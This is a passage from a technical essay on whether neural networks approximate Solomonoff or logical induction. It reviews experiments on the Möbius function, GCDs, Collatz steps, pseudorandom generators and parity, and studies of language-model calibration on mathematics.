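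A number is *squarefree* if no square larger than 1 divides it. For example, 30 = 2 × 3 × 5 is squarefree, but 12 isn't because it is a multiple of 4. The *Möbius function* μ is 0 for numbers that aren't squarefree. For the others, it is +1 if the number of prime factors is even and −1 if it is odd, so μ(6) = +1 and μ(30) = −1. The obvious way to compute μ is to find the prime factors first, and Lowry-Duda knew of no method that does much better (*Studying number theory with deep learning*, 2025).

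About 60.79% of numbers are squarefree (exactly $6/\pi^2$), so a predictor that always answers "squarefree" is right that often. A predictor given the number can do far better by answering "not squarefree" for multiples of 4, 9 and 25 and "squarefree" for everything else. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg has used this example to warn that a network might reach high accuracy with almost no understanding.

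To find out whether networks could learn anything deeper, Lowry-Duda replaced each input number with a list of its remainders after division by each of the first 100 primes, from 2 to 541. The list for 25 starts with 1, 1, 0 and ends with 25. By the Chinese remainder theorem, such a list determines the number. For numbers up to $10^{13}$, the remainders for the first 13 primes are enough, because the product of those primes is about $3 \times 10^{14}$.

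In a smaller case, suppose a number below 30 leaves remainders *a*, *b* and *c* when divided by 2, 3 and 5. The number can be rebuilt as the remainder of $15a + 10b + 6c$ after division by 30. Remainders of 0, 0 and 2 give 12, and remainders of 0, 0 and 1 give 6. Both are multiples of 2 and 3, but only 12 is a multiple of 4, and you can't tell that from any single remainder.

The networks were four-layer Transformers with about 10 million parameters. Lowry-Duda sampled two million numbers up to $10^{13}$ and held out 200,000 of them. After two passes of 100,000 examples each, the best network predicted squarefreeness with 70.64% accuracy, which did not improve with much longer training.

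Had the networks learned to rebuild the numbers? A series of further experiments suggested otherwise.

- Networks that received the remainders for the first ten primes couldn't output the number.
- With all 100 remainders, networks couldn't tell whether the number was below $5 \times 10^{12}$, and did poorly at finding its remainder after division by 4.
- With the remainder for 3 left out, they couldn't work it out from the other 99.
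- With the next hundred primes, 547 to 1,223, which also determine the number, they predicted squarefreeness no better than chance.
- With only the remainders for 2 and 3, they reached 70.1%.

The last result led to the explanation. Every even squarefree number is twice an odd squarefree number, so there are as many even ones up to $N$ as odd ones up to $N/2$. Two thirds of squarefree numbers are therefore odd and one third are even. Since half of all numbers are even, the chance of being squarefree is

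$$\frac{\frac13 \times 0.6079}{\frac12} \approx 0.405 \text{ for even numbers,} \qquad \frac{\frac23 \times 0.6079}{\frac12} \approx 0.811 \text{ for odd numbers.}$$

A predictor that answers "not squarefree" for even numbers and "squarefree" for odd numbers is correct for about 59.5% of even numbers and 81.1% of odd numbers, an average of 70.3%.

The other remainders add very little. If a prime $p$ divides the number, the chance that the number is squarefree is multiplied by $p/(p+1)$, and if it doesn't, by $p^2/(p^2-1)$. An odd multiple of 3, 5 and 7, for example, has only a 44% chance of being squarefree, so the best answer is "not squarefree", but such numbers are rare. Lowry-Duda calculated that a predictor using the first 25 primes in this way would be right 70.34% of the time. The network was right 70.64% of the time (14,127 out of 20,000), with a sampling error of about 0.3 percentage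 points, so the difference needs no further explanation.

The network wasn't simply labelling odd numbers squarefree and even numbers not squarefree, though. That rule would correctly label 76% of the numbers with a square factor and 67% of the squarefree ones, while the network got 59% and 78%. It must have labelled many even numbers squarefree. This loses little accuracy if they are the even numbers with no small odd factors, because an even number that isn't a multiple of 3, 5 or 7 has a 48% chance of being squarefree.

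Lowry-Duda also trained networks to predict μ itself, and they reached 50.98% accuracy. Answering 0 for even numbers and +1 for odd ones would be right about 50% of the time. The networks seemed to choose between +1 and −1 at random, and they did no better than chance when training and testing included only squarefree numbers. Lowry-Duda challenges readers to train a model that tells the two signs apart more than 51% of the time, using inputs that a computer can calculate quickly.

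### The fast method that the networks missed

Anyone who can do arithmetic with the remainders can still use the method Lowry-Duda tried to hide. Rebuilding a number from its remainders and testing it for divisibility by 4, 9 and 25 both take time that grows only polynomially with the number's length. Of all numbers, $\frac34 \times \frac89 \times \frac{24}{25} = 64\%$ are divisible by none of the three, and 60.8% are squarefree. Calling a number squarefree exactly when none of the three divides it is therefore wrong only 3.2% of the time, an accuracy of nearly 97%.

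Suppose an efficient program lists ever longer integers by their remainders, one a day, and a logical inductor prices the claim that each is squarefree. If it charged 40 cents a share for even numbers and 81 cents for odd ones, a trader could reconstruct the integers and profit from both even and odd numbers. The trader would sell shares for every multiple of 4, 9 or 25, since those shares are worthless, and buy shares for the rest, 95% of which would pay a dollar if the listed integers are typical. No trader can keep profiting from a logical inductor this way forever. On later days traders also have time to test for divisibility by 49, 121 and larger squares, so the prices of nearly all the claims must end up close to 0 or 1.

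Solomonoff induction would find the rule sooner than the network. One version uses a mixture over programs that read the inputs and predict only the answers. If a 1,000-bit program computes μ by trial division, this mixture makes at most about 1,000 mistakes, however many examples it sees. A predictor with an error rate like the network's would make about 530,000 mistakes in 1.8 million examples.

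| | Is the number squarefree? | Is μ +1 or −1? |
|---|---|---|
| Lowry-Duda's networks | About 71% right | About 50% right |
| Logical inductor, in the long run | Nearly certain for almost all numbers | About 50–50, if no fast method exists |
| Solomonoff induction | Nearly certain after a limited number of mistakes | Nearly certain after a limited number of mistakes |

Logical induction would lead us to expect the networks' failure to predict the sign of μ, and *On (not) learning the Möbius function* (Pozdnyakov, 2026) has since proved that the task is difficult for several standard training methods. To predict squarefreeness, the networks used a crude statistic even though a fast and nearly perfect method existed. This counts against using logical induction to predict what a network of this size will learn from two million examples. It doesn't refute the theorem, because a market could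 make the same error on any finite number of days and still be a logical inductor. Lowry-Duda cautions that a failed experiment can't show whether the model was too small, the data too few or the inputs uninformative. For squarefreeness, the inputs were informative enough, so the problem lies in the network or its training.

### Greatest common divisors

Lowry-Duda's setup followed Charton's in *Learning the greatest common divisor* (2023). The greatest common divisor, or GCD, is the largest number that divides two numbers exactly, and Euclid's algorithm finds it quickly by repeated division. Dividing 160 by 120 leaves a remainder of 40, and 40 divides 120 exactly, so the GCD of 160 and 120 is 40.

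Charton trained four-layer Transformers to find the greatest common divisor (GCD) of random pairs of numbers up to a million, written in different bases. In base *B*, each digit stands for a multiple of a power of *B*, as with tens and hundreds in base 10. About 61% of random pairs have a GCD of 1, so a model that always answered 1 would be right that often.

| Base | Accuracy on random pairs | GCDs from 1 to 100 that the network predicts correctly |
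|---|---|---|
| 31 | 61.3% | 2 |
| 10 | 84.7% | 13 |
| 420 | 96.8% | 38 |

None of these networks had learned Euclid's algorithm. In base 10, a number's last digit shows whether 2 or 5 divides it, and its last two digits show whether 4 or 25 does. The base-10 network learned such tests and gave the largest common divisor it could detect. It answered 20 for pairs with a GCD of 20, but 5 for pairs with a GCD of 15 and 1 for pairs with a GCD of 7. Nearly all pairs with the same GCD received the same answer, right or wrong. Because 31 is prime, the base-31 network answered 1 for nearly every pair. Base 420 allows more of these tests, since 420 is divisible by 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7.

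These answers are the best available to a predictor that can't detect other factors. If 5 is the largest common divisor it can find, the true GCD might be 5, 15, 35 or some other multiple, but 5 is right 84% of the time because larger divisors are rarer. Accuracy depends only on the top answer, so it doesn't show whether the network gave 5 a probability near 84% or near 100%. The pattern also depends on larger GCDs being rarer. When Charton trained networks on pairs in which every GCD was equally common, the answers no longer followed these simple rules, as we should expect if no single answer is more likely than the rest.

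Networks sometimes learned further divisors after a long delay. One network that used base 1,000 made no visible progress for about 100 epochs of 300,000 examples each. Its accuracy on cases with a GCD of 3 then rose from 0.2% to 93% within five epochs, and it soon combined 3 with the divisors it already detected. A flat loss curve is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned all it can.

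Changing the training examples helped much more. Charton made short numbers as common as long ones, so the networks saw many easy problems like the GCD of 6 and 9. In base 10, the number of correct GCDs rose from 13 to 48. By also making large GCDs more common, Charton raised the highest count in any base to 91. The function was the same throughout, and Solomonoff's predictor would learn it from either choice of examples with a limited number of mistakes.

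### Loops of unknown length

The Collatz rule halves an even number and replaces an odd number $n$ by $(3n+1)/2$. Starting from 7, it gives 11, 17, 26 and 13. A *long Collatz step* starts from an odd number, applies $(3n+1)/2$ until the result is even, and then halves it until the result is odd, so it takes 7 to 13. The computation has two loops, whose lengths depend on the starting number. For 7, the first loop runs three times and the second runs once.

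Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, trained a separate network for each number base from 2 to 57 to make this jump for odd numbers up to $10^{12}$. After 300 million examples, accuracy was 99.7% in bases 24 and 32, 37% in base 11 and 25% in base 3.

The networks learned classes of numbers in the same order whatever the base. Each pair of loop lengths corresponds to a particular binary ending, and a network correctly predicted either almost all the numbers with a given ending or almost none of them. Both loops have length one for numbers ending in 001, which make up a quarter of odd numbers. The base-3 network had learned only this class. The base-11 network had also learned numbers ending in 1011, another eighth of odd numbers, which brought its total to 37.5%.

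Most of the wrong answers came from correct arithmetic with the wrong number of steps. In base 27, for numbers that need one upward step, the network had learned to halve at most three times, so it would stop at three even if the answer required five. Under this pattern, the upward step takes 21 to 32, and three halvings then give 4. The correct answer is 1.

Guessing three halvings is reasonable for a network that can't distinguish three from more, since three is correct in half of those cases. But an answer of 4 can't be right, because a long Collatz step always ends on an odd number. A quarter of the base-27 network's answers were even and therefore wrong. This is easy to check, because a number in base 27 is even exactly when its digits add up to an even number. A logical inductor would eventually give even answers almost no probability. It would also learn to compute the whole function,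 which takes at most a few steps for each binary digit of the input.

### Predicting pseudorandom generators

Computers often produce "random" numbers with a short program called a pseudorandom number generator. A *linear congruential generator* multiplies the previous number by a constant $a$, adds another constant $c$, and keeps the remainder after division by a modulus $m$:

$$x_{t+1} = (a x_t + c) \bmod m$$

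With $a = 5$, $c = 3$, $m = 16$ and a first number of 1, the generator produces 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14 and so on. The numbers look irregular, but they alternate between odd and even, and their remainders after division by 4 repeat the cycle 1, 0, 3, 2. Whenever such a generator has the longest possible cycle and $m$ is a power of two, the lowest binary digit repeats every two steps, the next every four, and the next every eight.

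In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers on many such sequences and tested them on values of $a$ and $c$ absent from the training data. The networks predicted these new sequences for moduli up to $2^{32}$. The number of terms they needed grew roughly as $m^{1/4}$, so a modulus 16 times larger required only twice as many terms.

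The researchers could trace the method in the smaller networks. To predict a term, the network attends most strongly to the term $2^k$ steps back, for the largest $k$ that fits in the sequence so far. That earlier term has the same lowest $k$ binary digits, so the network copies them. It works out the higher digits from terms at other regular distances. Accuracy therefore jumps at the 2nd, 4th, 8th and 16th terms, and so on. When the modulus was also unknown, a deeper network first estimated it from the largest number it had seen.

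NumPy, a widely used software library, by default uses a harder kind, the *permuted congruential generator*, which runs a linear congruential generator internally and outputs only a scrambled part of each number. Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, found that a Transformer could predict small versions with over 90% accuracy after about $\frac12\sqrt{m}$ outputs, which is 128 for $m = 2^{16}$ and 1,024 for $m = 2^{22}$. When each number was cut to its top binary digit but not scrambled, the network still reached 95% accuracy by the 256th number.

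These results go beyond published attacks that assume the attacker knows the modulus and the multiplier. A logical inductor would also learn to predict ever longer linear generators, because fast methods for doing so exist. The networks' success here resembles what the theory predicts and is much more impressive than their attempts to rebuild numbers from remainders.

The network's predictions were still far from the best possible. For $m = 2^{16}$, Tao and Barkeshli's generators have $2^{14}$ suitable multipliers, $2^{15}$ suitable increments and $2^{16}$ starting states, or 45 bits of unknowns in all. Each output reveals up to 8 bits, so a predictor that averaged over every combination would be close to certain after about six outputs, while the network needed 128. This average minimises the network's training loss, but computing it directly would mean checking some 35 trillion combinations,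 and Solomonoff's theory doesn't take that work into account.

Training also became harder as the generators grew. For moduli of $2^{20}$ and above, the networks made almost no progress within the training budget unless they started from the weights of a network trained on a smaller modulus, with some sequences from the smaller modulus added to the training data. NumPy's default generator has a 128-bit state, so if the square-root rule still held at that size, a network would need about $9 \times 10^{18}$ outputs before it could predict the next one.

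### The same number written differently

How the researchers wrote the numbers often mattered more than anything else about the experiment. Lowry-Duda represented numbers by their remainders, which hid square factors that ordinary digits can reveal. Bases with many small divisors exposed common divisors, and even bases exposed the binary endings that control a long Collatz step. In Tao and colleagues' experiments on generators with an unknown modulus, moduli that were powers of two were easier to learn in base $2^8$, and powers of three were easier in base $3^5$.

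Notation affects these networks much more than it affects Solomonoff's predictor or a logical inductor. The base-3 Collatz network got about 75,000 of 100,000 test numbers wrong, while the base-24 network got 243 wrong. If a 500-bit program converts one notation to another, Solomonoff's predictor can make at most about 500 extra mistakes, because every program in the old notation has a counterpart that converts the input first. In a logical inductor, a trader can convert between bases in polynomial time before betting, so the notation doesn't affect which patterns the market eventually learns.

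A network must learn the conversion in training and carry it out within a fixed number of steps. These networks gave their answers directly. Other work has found that models add long numbers more reliably when they write out the intermediate steps. Adding parameters alone didn't help in Charton's experiments. In base 30, a network with fewer than 300,000 parameters predicted GCDs with 93.3% accuracy, and one with 714 million reached 93.4%. In base 31, networks of every size stayed at about 61%.

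## Which patterns does gradient descent miss that the ideals would find?

Solomonoff's predictor and logical inductors both eventually learn any pattern that a short, fast program produces, but gradient descent has no such guarantee. Lowry-Duda's networks did not learn a fast test for squarefree numbers, but that was a single experiment. Theorists have proved that gradient descent fails on a simpler problem, parity, under fairly general conditions.

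### Finding a hidden subset by algebra

In the parity problem, each example is a string of bits with a label. The label is 1 if a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. The learner has to work out which bits are in the subset.

Suppose the strings have three bits. Let $s_1$ be 1 if the first bit counts and 0 if it doesn't, and define $s_2$ and $s_3$ in the same way. Each example then gives an equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

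| Example | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1 | $s_1 + s_2 = 1$ |
| 011 | 1 | $s_2 + s_3 = 1$ |
| 111 | 0 | $s_1 + s_2 + s_3 = 0$ |

Subtracting the first equation from the third leaves $s_3 = 1$. The second then gives $s_2 = 0$ and the first gives $s_1 = 1$, so the first and third bits count.

The same method, Gaussian elimination, works for long strings. With 100 bits, 110 random examples identify the subset more than 99.9% of the time, and the algebra takes about a million steps. Because 100 bits are enough to specify any subset, the number of mistakes Solomonoff's predictor would make is at most about 100 plus the length, in bits, of a short piece of code. A trader in a logical induction market could run the elimination on the labels already revealed and bet on the rest.

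### Why the gradient says so little about the subset

At each step, gradient descent estimates how the average loss would change if each weight changed slightly. With squared error, the hidden subset affects this estimate only through the average value of the product of the label and $g(x)$, where $g(x)$ is the rate at which the network's output changes with the weight. Training can therefore make progress only if the label correlates with $g(x)$ for at least one weight.

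In the three-bit example, suppose we guess that the first and second bits count. This guess gives the right label for exactly four of the eight possible strings. So does every other wrong guess, even one that includes a correct bit, so a learner that compares guesses by their scores can't tell when it is close.

The function $g$ needn't itself be a parity, but it can't correlate with many parities at once. Write the label for subset $S$ as $\chi_S(x) = \pm 1$. Over uniformly random $n$-bit strings, every function $g$ satisfies

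$$\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[g(x)\,\chi_S(x)\big]\Big)^2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[g(x)^2\big]}{2^n}$$

where the sum runs over all $2^n$ subsets. If $g^2$ averages 1, the typical correlation is $2^{-n/2}$. That is about 0.35 for three bits and about $10^{-15}$ for 100. Detecting a correlation of $10^{-15}$ against ordinary sampling noise would take about $10^{30}$ examples. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, credit Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues with a 2017 bound on gradients that rests on this fact.

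### The statistical-query lower bound

In 1993, Michael Kearns had introduced a more general way to study such learners. In a *statistical query*, the learner requests the average of some function of an example and its label. The function takes values between −1 and 1, and the answer may be wrong by up to a tolerance τ. The *statistical-query dimension* of a class of functions is the largest number $d$ such that the class contains $d$ functions whose pairwise correlations are all at most $1/d$ in size.

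Reyzin (2020), in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, sets out the main lower bound, which dates from 1994. If the tolerance never falls below τ, a learner needs at least

$$\frac{d\tau^2 - 1}{2}$$

queries to be sure of finding a predictor whose correlation with the target is at least τ. Over uniformly random strings, different parities have zero correlation, so $d = 2^n$. For 100 bits and a tolerance of 0.001, the bound is about $6 \times 10^{23}$ queries. A query can have a correlation above 0.001 with at most a million parities, so an answer of "no correlation" rules out at most a million of the $10^{30}$ candidates.

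This bound limits what a learner can find out from averages, however much computing power it has. It needs no unproved assumption about which problems are hard to compute. But it assumes that the errors in the answers can be as unhelpful as the tolerance allows. It also shows only that every algorithm fails on some subset, which leaves open whether a particular subset is hard.

In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) address both limitations. They study networks with one hidden layer, Gaussian starting weights and random noise added at each training step. The objective is the correlation between the output and the label. For any fixed subset, the number of steps needed for meaningful progress grows exponentially with the subset's size. This is true even when the subset includes every bit, so there is no hidden subset to find. A network with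 101 hidden neurons can compute the parity of 100 bits exactly, so the obstacle is training. The theorem's constants are loose, though, so with noise of standard deviation 1 and a network just wide enough for the task, it covers only parities of more than a thousand bits.

Some forms of gradient descent are not limited by the statistical-query bound. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) proves that training on batches of $b$ examples can simulate any method that learns from individual examples if the rounding error in the gradients is below $1/(8b)$. For batches of 256, that is 1/2,048, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic easily achieves. However, the proof uses a network built for the purpose. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) similarly shows that stochastic gradient descent can learn parity from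 specially chosen starting weights, but in the paper's experiment an ordinary network with random starting weights failed to learn it.

Noisy labels complicate the comparison with the ideals, because a single wrong label can ruin Gaussian elimination. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* gives a fast method for learning parities despite random label errors when the parity can depend only on the first few bits, and proves that no statistical query algorithm can learn even this restricted class efficiently. Researchers have conjectured that no fast method can learn general parities from noisy labels. If they are right, a logical inductor would miss the pattern too, and only Solomonoff's predictor would find it.

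### When networks do learn parities

Networks can learn parities when only a few bits matter. There are only 19,600 ways to choose three bits from 50, so a gradient has far fewer candidates to distinguish. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained 15 kinds of network on strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits, with parities that depended on two, three or four of them. With a suitable learning rate, every kind found the relevant bits within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. For strings of $n$ bits with $k$ relevant, the number of steps grew roughly as $n^{O(k)}$, close to the statistical-query limit.

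Most of these networks showed no visible improvement for a long time and then suddenly reached perfect accuracy. Barak and colleagues found that the gradient had been slowly strengthening the relevant weights all along. None of the runs succeeded early, as some would have if the networks had been searching at random. Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, later proved that a variant of gradient descent that uses only the sign of each gradient can learn from about $n^{k-1}$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. They describe this as matching the lower bound. Gaussian elimination needs only about $n$ examples, whatever $k$ is.

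Learning the pattern by gradient descent soon becomes impractical as the number of relevant bits grows. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) trained a 75-million-parameter network on 100,000 strings of 100 bits, only ten of which determined the label. The network labelled every training example correctly but only 50.7% of new ones. With 20-bit strings, it still scored only 53.9%, even though there are just 184,756 possible subsets of ten bits.

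### Training on intermediate steps

A long parity is much easier to learn if the training data break it into short ones. A learner can find the parity of eight bits by combining them in four pairs, combining the four results into two, and then combining those two. Each step involves only two earlier values, and 64 bits form only 2,016 pairs, so the gradient for each step contains a usable signal.

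Kim and Suzuki prove that a one-layer Transformer can learn any such parity in a single gradient update if the training data supply the correct value at every step. For $n$-bit strings, it needs slightly more than $n^2$ examples. They tested this on 100,000 strings of 64 bits, with 32 bits in the hidden subset. A network trained only on final answers learned nothing, while one that received the correct earlier values as it learned each step solved the problem. When the network had to rely on its own earlier values, it also needed a check that blocked later steps until the earlier ones were reliable.

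The intermediate values also reveal most of the answer, since whoever supplies the parity of bits 1 and 4 has to know that both belong to the subset. The ideals would find the subset from the final labels alone.

How well a network learns a pattern can depend on how common worked examples are in its training data. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers on the parity of all 50 bits in a string. Some training answers were worked, listing the running parity after each bit, and the others gave only the result. When a quarter of the answers were worked, the networks learned to produce correct worked answers a quarter of the time and guessed otherwise, so sampling their answers gave an accuracy of 25% + ½ × 75% = 62.5%. But when the networks always chose the most likely next symbol, they skipped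 the working and did no better than chance, even after more than 12 million examples.

The threshold is one third. Every worked answer begins with the value of the first bit, and half of the short answers begin with the same value by chance. After writing that value, the network continues only if worked answers are more than half as common as short ones, which means they make up more than one third of all answers.

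Reinforcement learning can push the share of worked answers over this threshold. Suppose a quarter of a network's answers are worked and always correct, and the rest are correct half the time. Worked answers then make up 25/62.5, or 40%, of its correct answers. Training on only the correct answers makes worked answers common enough for the network to prefer them. In the experiments, accuracy rose from chance to 100% after very few updates. The networks had already learned the method from the worked examples, so the reward didn't teach them a new one.

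Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, find a similar contrast in an upper bound on the error for new strings. The bound grows linearly with the string's length when the model writes out its steps, and exponentially when it doesn't. It assumes that the learner finds solutions that have small weights and are barely affected by small changes to those weights. An upper bound can't prove that a model fails when it doesn't write out its steps, but this one fits the experiments.

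### Pozdnyakov's theorems on the Möbius function

Pozdnyakov's theorems of April 2026 concern a single function, the Möbius function μ, which Lowry-Duda's networks had failed to learn. They cover fully connected networks of any depth and width, with Gaussian starting weights. The network receives an integer in one of two encodings:

- its remainders after division by $d$ different primes
- its $d$ digits in a fixed prime base, such as 2 or 3.

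Each remainder or digit becomes a point on a circle. For example, a remainder of 2 after division by 5 becomes the point two fifths of the way round.

Training uses *noisy gradient descent*, in which each step follows the average gradient over all the integers in the range, with a cap on each integer's contribution, and adds Gaussian noise. The number of steps, the cap and the inverse of the noise level may each grow only polynomially with $d$. Under these limits, the network almost never does noticeably better than answering 0 every time, which has an average squared error of about 0.61. For remainders, the chance of an improvement of at least $d^{-c}$, for any fixed $c$, eventually falls below every power of $1/d$. For digits, it is below $e^{-A d^{1/10}}$ for some positive constant $A$.

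The proof uses symmetry to avoid the problem of particular targets. Rotating the circles turns μ into a different function of the inputs. A network of this kind starts with no preferred direction, so it must do equally well on every rotated version. But no single function correlates noticeably with many of them. For remainders, the low correlation follows from a theorem that Harold Davenport proved in 1937. For digits, Pozdnyakov extended work on binary digits by Ben Green and Jean Bourgain. The proof needs no unproved hypothesis, though the generalised Riemann hypothesis would sharpen the bounds.

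Pozdnyakov names three ways around the result: a different encoding, a method that can detect the rotations, or a training method outside the types covered. A Transformer that learns its own representation of the digits and trains by stochastic gradient descent avoids the result in all three ways, but Pozdnyakov still expects it to fail. The theorems also hold only for sufficiently large $d$. With 1,024 digits, $d^{1/10}$ is only 2, so they may not apply to experiments of the size people have run.

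Unlike parity, μ has no known fast algorithm, so we wouldn't expect a logical inductor to predict its sign either. But the theorems don't depend on how hard μ is to compute. If somebody found a fast algorithm, a logical inductor would learn to use it, while the networks in the theorems would still fail.

### A sample bound for a whole class of functions

*Arithmetic Functions and Learning Theory* (Burstein, Iosevich and Sant, 2026) proves a different kind of limit, on how few examples a learner can use. It considers the class of functions that label the squarefree numbers up to $R$ with +1 or −1 and whose Fourier transforms spread widely enough over different frequencies. This class includes μ. Any learner that succeeds on every function in the class, whatever the distribution of examples, needs a number of examples proportional to $R$.

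The class is so large that it contains every possible labelling of some fixed fraction of the numbers up to $R$. The labels a learner has seen then give no information about the others, much as in the No Free Lunch argument. The bound therefore applies to Solomonoff's predictor as well as to networks. But it doesn't show that μ itself takes many examples to learn. A program that always outputs μ needs no examples to get μ right, although it fails on the rest of the class. Burstein and colleagues say that their result concerns uniform success over the class, and note that μ has a very short description.

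Pozdnyakov studies a restricted learner on a single fixed target, whereas Burstein and colleagues allow any learner but require it to learn every target in the class. Only Pozdnyakov's approach distinguishes gradient descent from Solomonoff induction.

### Explaining networks whose training misses parity

Parity rules out a strong version of the claim that trained networks approximate Solomonoff induction. If that version were true, the number of examples needed to learn a pattern would depend mainly on the length of its shortest program. Choosing ten bits from 100 takes only 44 bits of information, yet Singhal and colleagues' network learned nothing useful from 100,000 examples. Logical induction has the same difficulty as an explanation, since Gaussian elimination can find the chosen bits quickly. The simplicity bias of untrained networks can't be a bias towards short programs in general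 either. An explanation based on these ideals would have to predict which short programs gradient descent can find.

A trained model with tools may still find a pattern like parity from examples in its prompt, even though gradient descent fails to learn it directly. Singhal and colleagues gave GPT-5-Thinking 100 examples of the same ten-bit parity, asked for up to five Python programs, and used another 100 examples to choose the best. The chosen program was right on all the new strings when the model could run code, but accuracy was 50.4% when it couldn't.

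Defenders of the ideals can also reply that natural data may rarely contain patterns like parity. Parity is hard to learn when the bits are independent and evenly split between 0 and 1, and small departures from this can reveal which bits determine the label. Suppose the label is the parity of 10 out of 100 bits, and each bit is independently 1 with probability 10%. Each of the 10 relevant bits has a correlation of about 0.08 with the label, and the others have none. A few thousand examples are enough to distinguish the relevant bits from the rest.

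Singhal and colleagues' results on five real datasets, on subjects such as income, diabetes and mushrooms, fit this reply. Their program search came within two percentage points of the best standard method on each, and beat them all only on mushrooms, by 1.4 points. The search found no strong patterns that only a program could capture, but it tried only a handful of programs, so it may have missed some. When they based the labels on SHA-256, the scrambling function, a short program again determined every label, but neither their search nor any of the standard methods did reliably better than chance.

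## Are language models calibrated and coherent about mathematics?

Large language models train on a great deal of mathematical text, unlike the networks that failed to learn parity and the Möbius function, which each trained on a single function. Language models can also output a probability that a claim is true, so we can test them for three properties that Garrabrant and colleagues proved for logical inductors. In the long run, a logical inductor's probabilities are calibrated and coherent, and no efficient rule can predict which way they will drift.

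### Three ways to read off a probability

Suppose we ask a model for 17 × 24 and it answers 408. There are three common ways to measure its confidence in that answer.

- The *token probability* is the probability that the model gave to "408" as the next piece of text.
- *Sampled agreement* is the share of repeated answers that agree. If we ask 50 times, with some randomness in each reply, and 30 replies are 408, the agreement is 60%.
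- *Stated confidence* is the figure that the model writes when we ask how likely its answer is to be right.

These numbers can differ even in a good model. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2026) explain why with the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that reports the odds should write "60%". A model that earns a reward for each correct prediction should answer "heads" every time, so its token probability for "heads" should approach 100%. A model that imitates text will say "heads" as often as people write it, which may be neither 60% nor 100% of the time. Similarly, a token probability of 99% for "true" after a mathematical question may mean only that "true" is the best single answer. Wagner and Abend recommend asking for the probability explicitly, unless developers have trained a separate estimator.

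### Calibration on problems with known answers

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured sampled agreement. They asked a model each question 50 times, grouped the answers that meant the same thing, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated in this sense if, for example, the largest group is right on 70% of the questions where it has a 70% share. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two of their four question sets were mathematical: GSM8K, which has school word problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2, which has mostly competition-level problems.

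*Base models*, which are trained only to predict text, were well calibrated on both sets when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models with under a billion parameters did about as well as large ones. This is some of the best evidence that language models can handle logical uncertainty. Each problem has a definite answer, but a model can't write out the steps to find it in a one-word reply, and how often a model gave an answer roughly matched how often such answers were right. Solomonoff's predictor would have no such uncertainty once it had identified the rule. The result isn't specific evidence for logical induction, though, because training to reduce log loss tends to produce calibration anyway.

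Further training often damaged this calibration. Instruction-tuned models, which developers train to follow requests, were typically overconfident. A comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B suggests that preference training was responsible. The base model and a version trained to imitate example answers were both fairly well calibrated, but the second version lost this calibration after further training on preferences between pairs of answers. As in the coin example, a model trained to give the preferred answer does best by giving it every time, so we should expect some loss of calibration in sampled agreement.

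*Chain-of-thought*, in which a model writes out its working before it answers, also worsened calibration on the mathematical problems. Base models became underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of them. For example, if 30 chains reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones, agreement is only 60%. Instruction-tuned models that wrote out their working were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the competition problems.

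Nakkiran and colleagues predicted that a base model would be calibrated only if it could predict from the question alone what mix of answers it would give. A model that has to work through a problem can't do this until it has finished, so they expected it to be poorly calibrated. To test this, they trained small add-ons to predict each model's mix of answers immediately. On GSM8K, the models whose add-ons succeeded were also better calibrated.

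One of the models in that check was Qwen2.5-7B. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had the same base model reason through mathematical problems and then state its confidence. It was right 56.1% of the time, with an *expected calibration error* of 0.39. To calculate this error, we group the answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. A model that is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 70 right has an error of 0.2.

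Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It raised Qwen's accuracy but left a calibration error of 0.26, and the stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues therefore changed the reward to

$$c - (q - c)^2$$

where $q$ is the stated confidence and $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.40 and stating 50% earns 0.45. In general, an accurate report about an answer with a chance $p$ of being right earns $p^2$, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

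A penalty based on log loss would not work as well, because the model could score higher by giving wrong answers on purpose. With natural logarithms, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct and a stated confidence of 50% would earn about −0.19 on average, while an answer that is certainly wrong, with a stated confidence of 0%, would earn 0.

The new reward cut the calibration error on mathematical problems to 0.10 and kept the gain in accuracy. Damani and colleagues note that a given answer is either right or wrong, but that a predictor with limited computation can still be uncertain which. Their reward trains a model to report this logical uncertainty.

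The improvement is uneven. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) gives results for two models trained with this reward, on a standard problem set (MATH) and on American school competitions (AMC and the harder AIME).

| Problems | Qwen3-14B: right | Qwen3-14B: calibration error | Llama 3.1 8B: right | Llama 3.1 8B: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 92.6% | 0.036 | 28.8% | 0.214 |
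| AMC 2023 | 71.7% | 0.084 | 10.0% | 0.301 |
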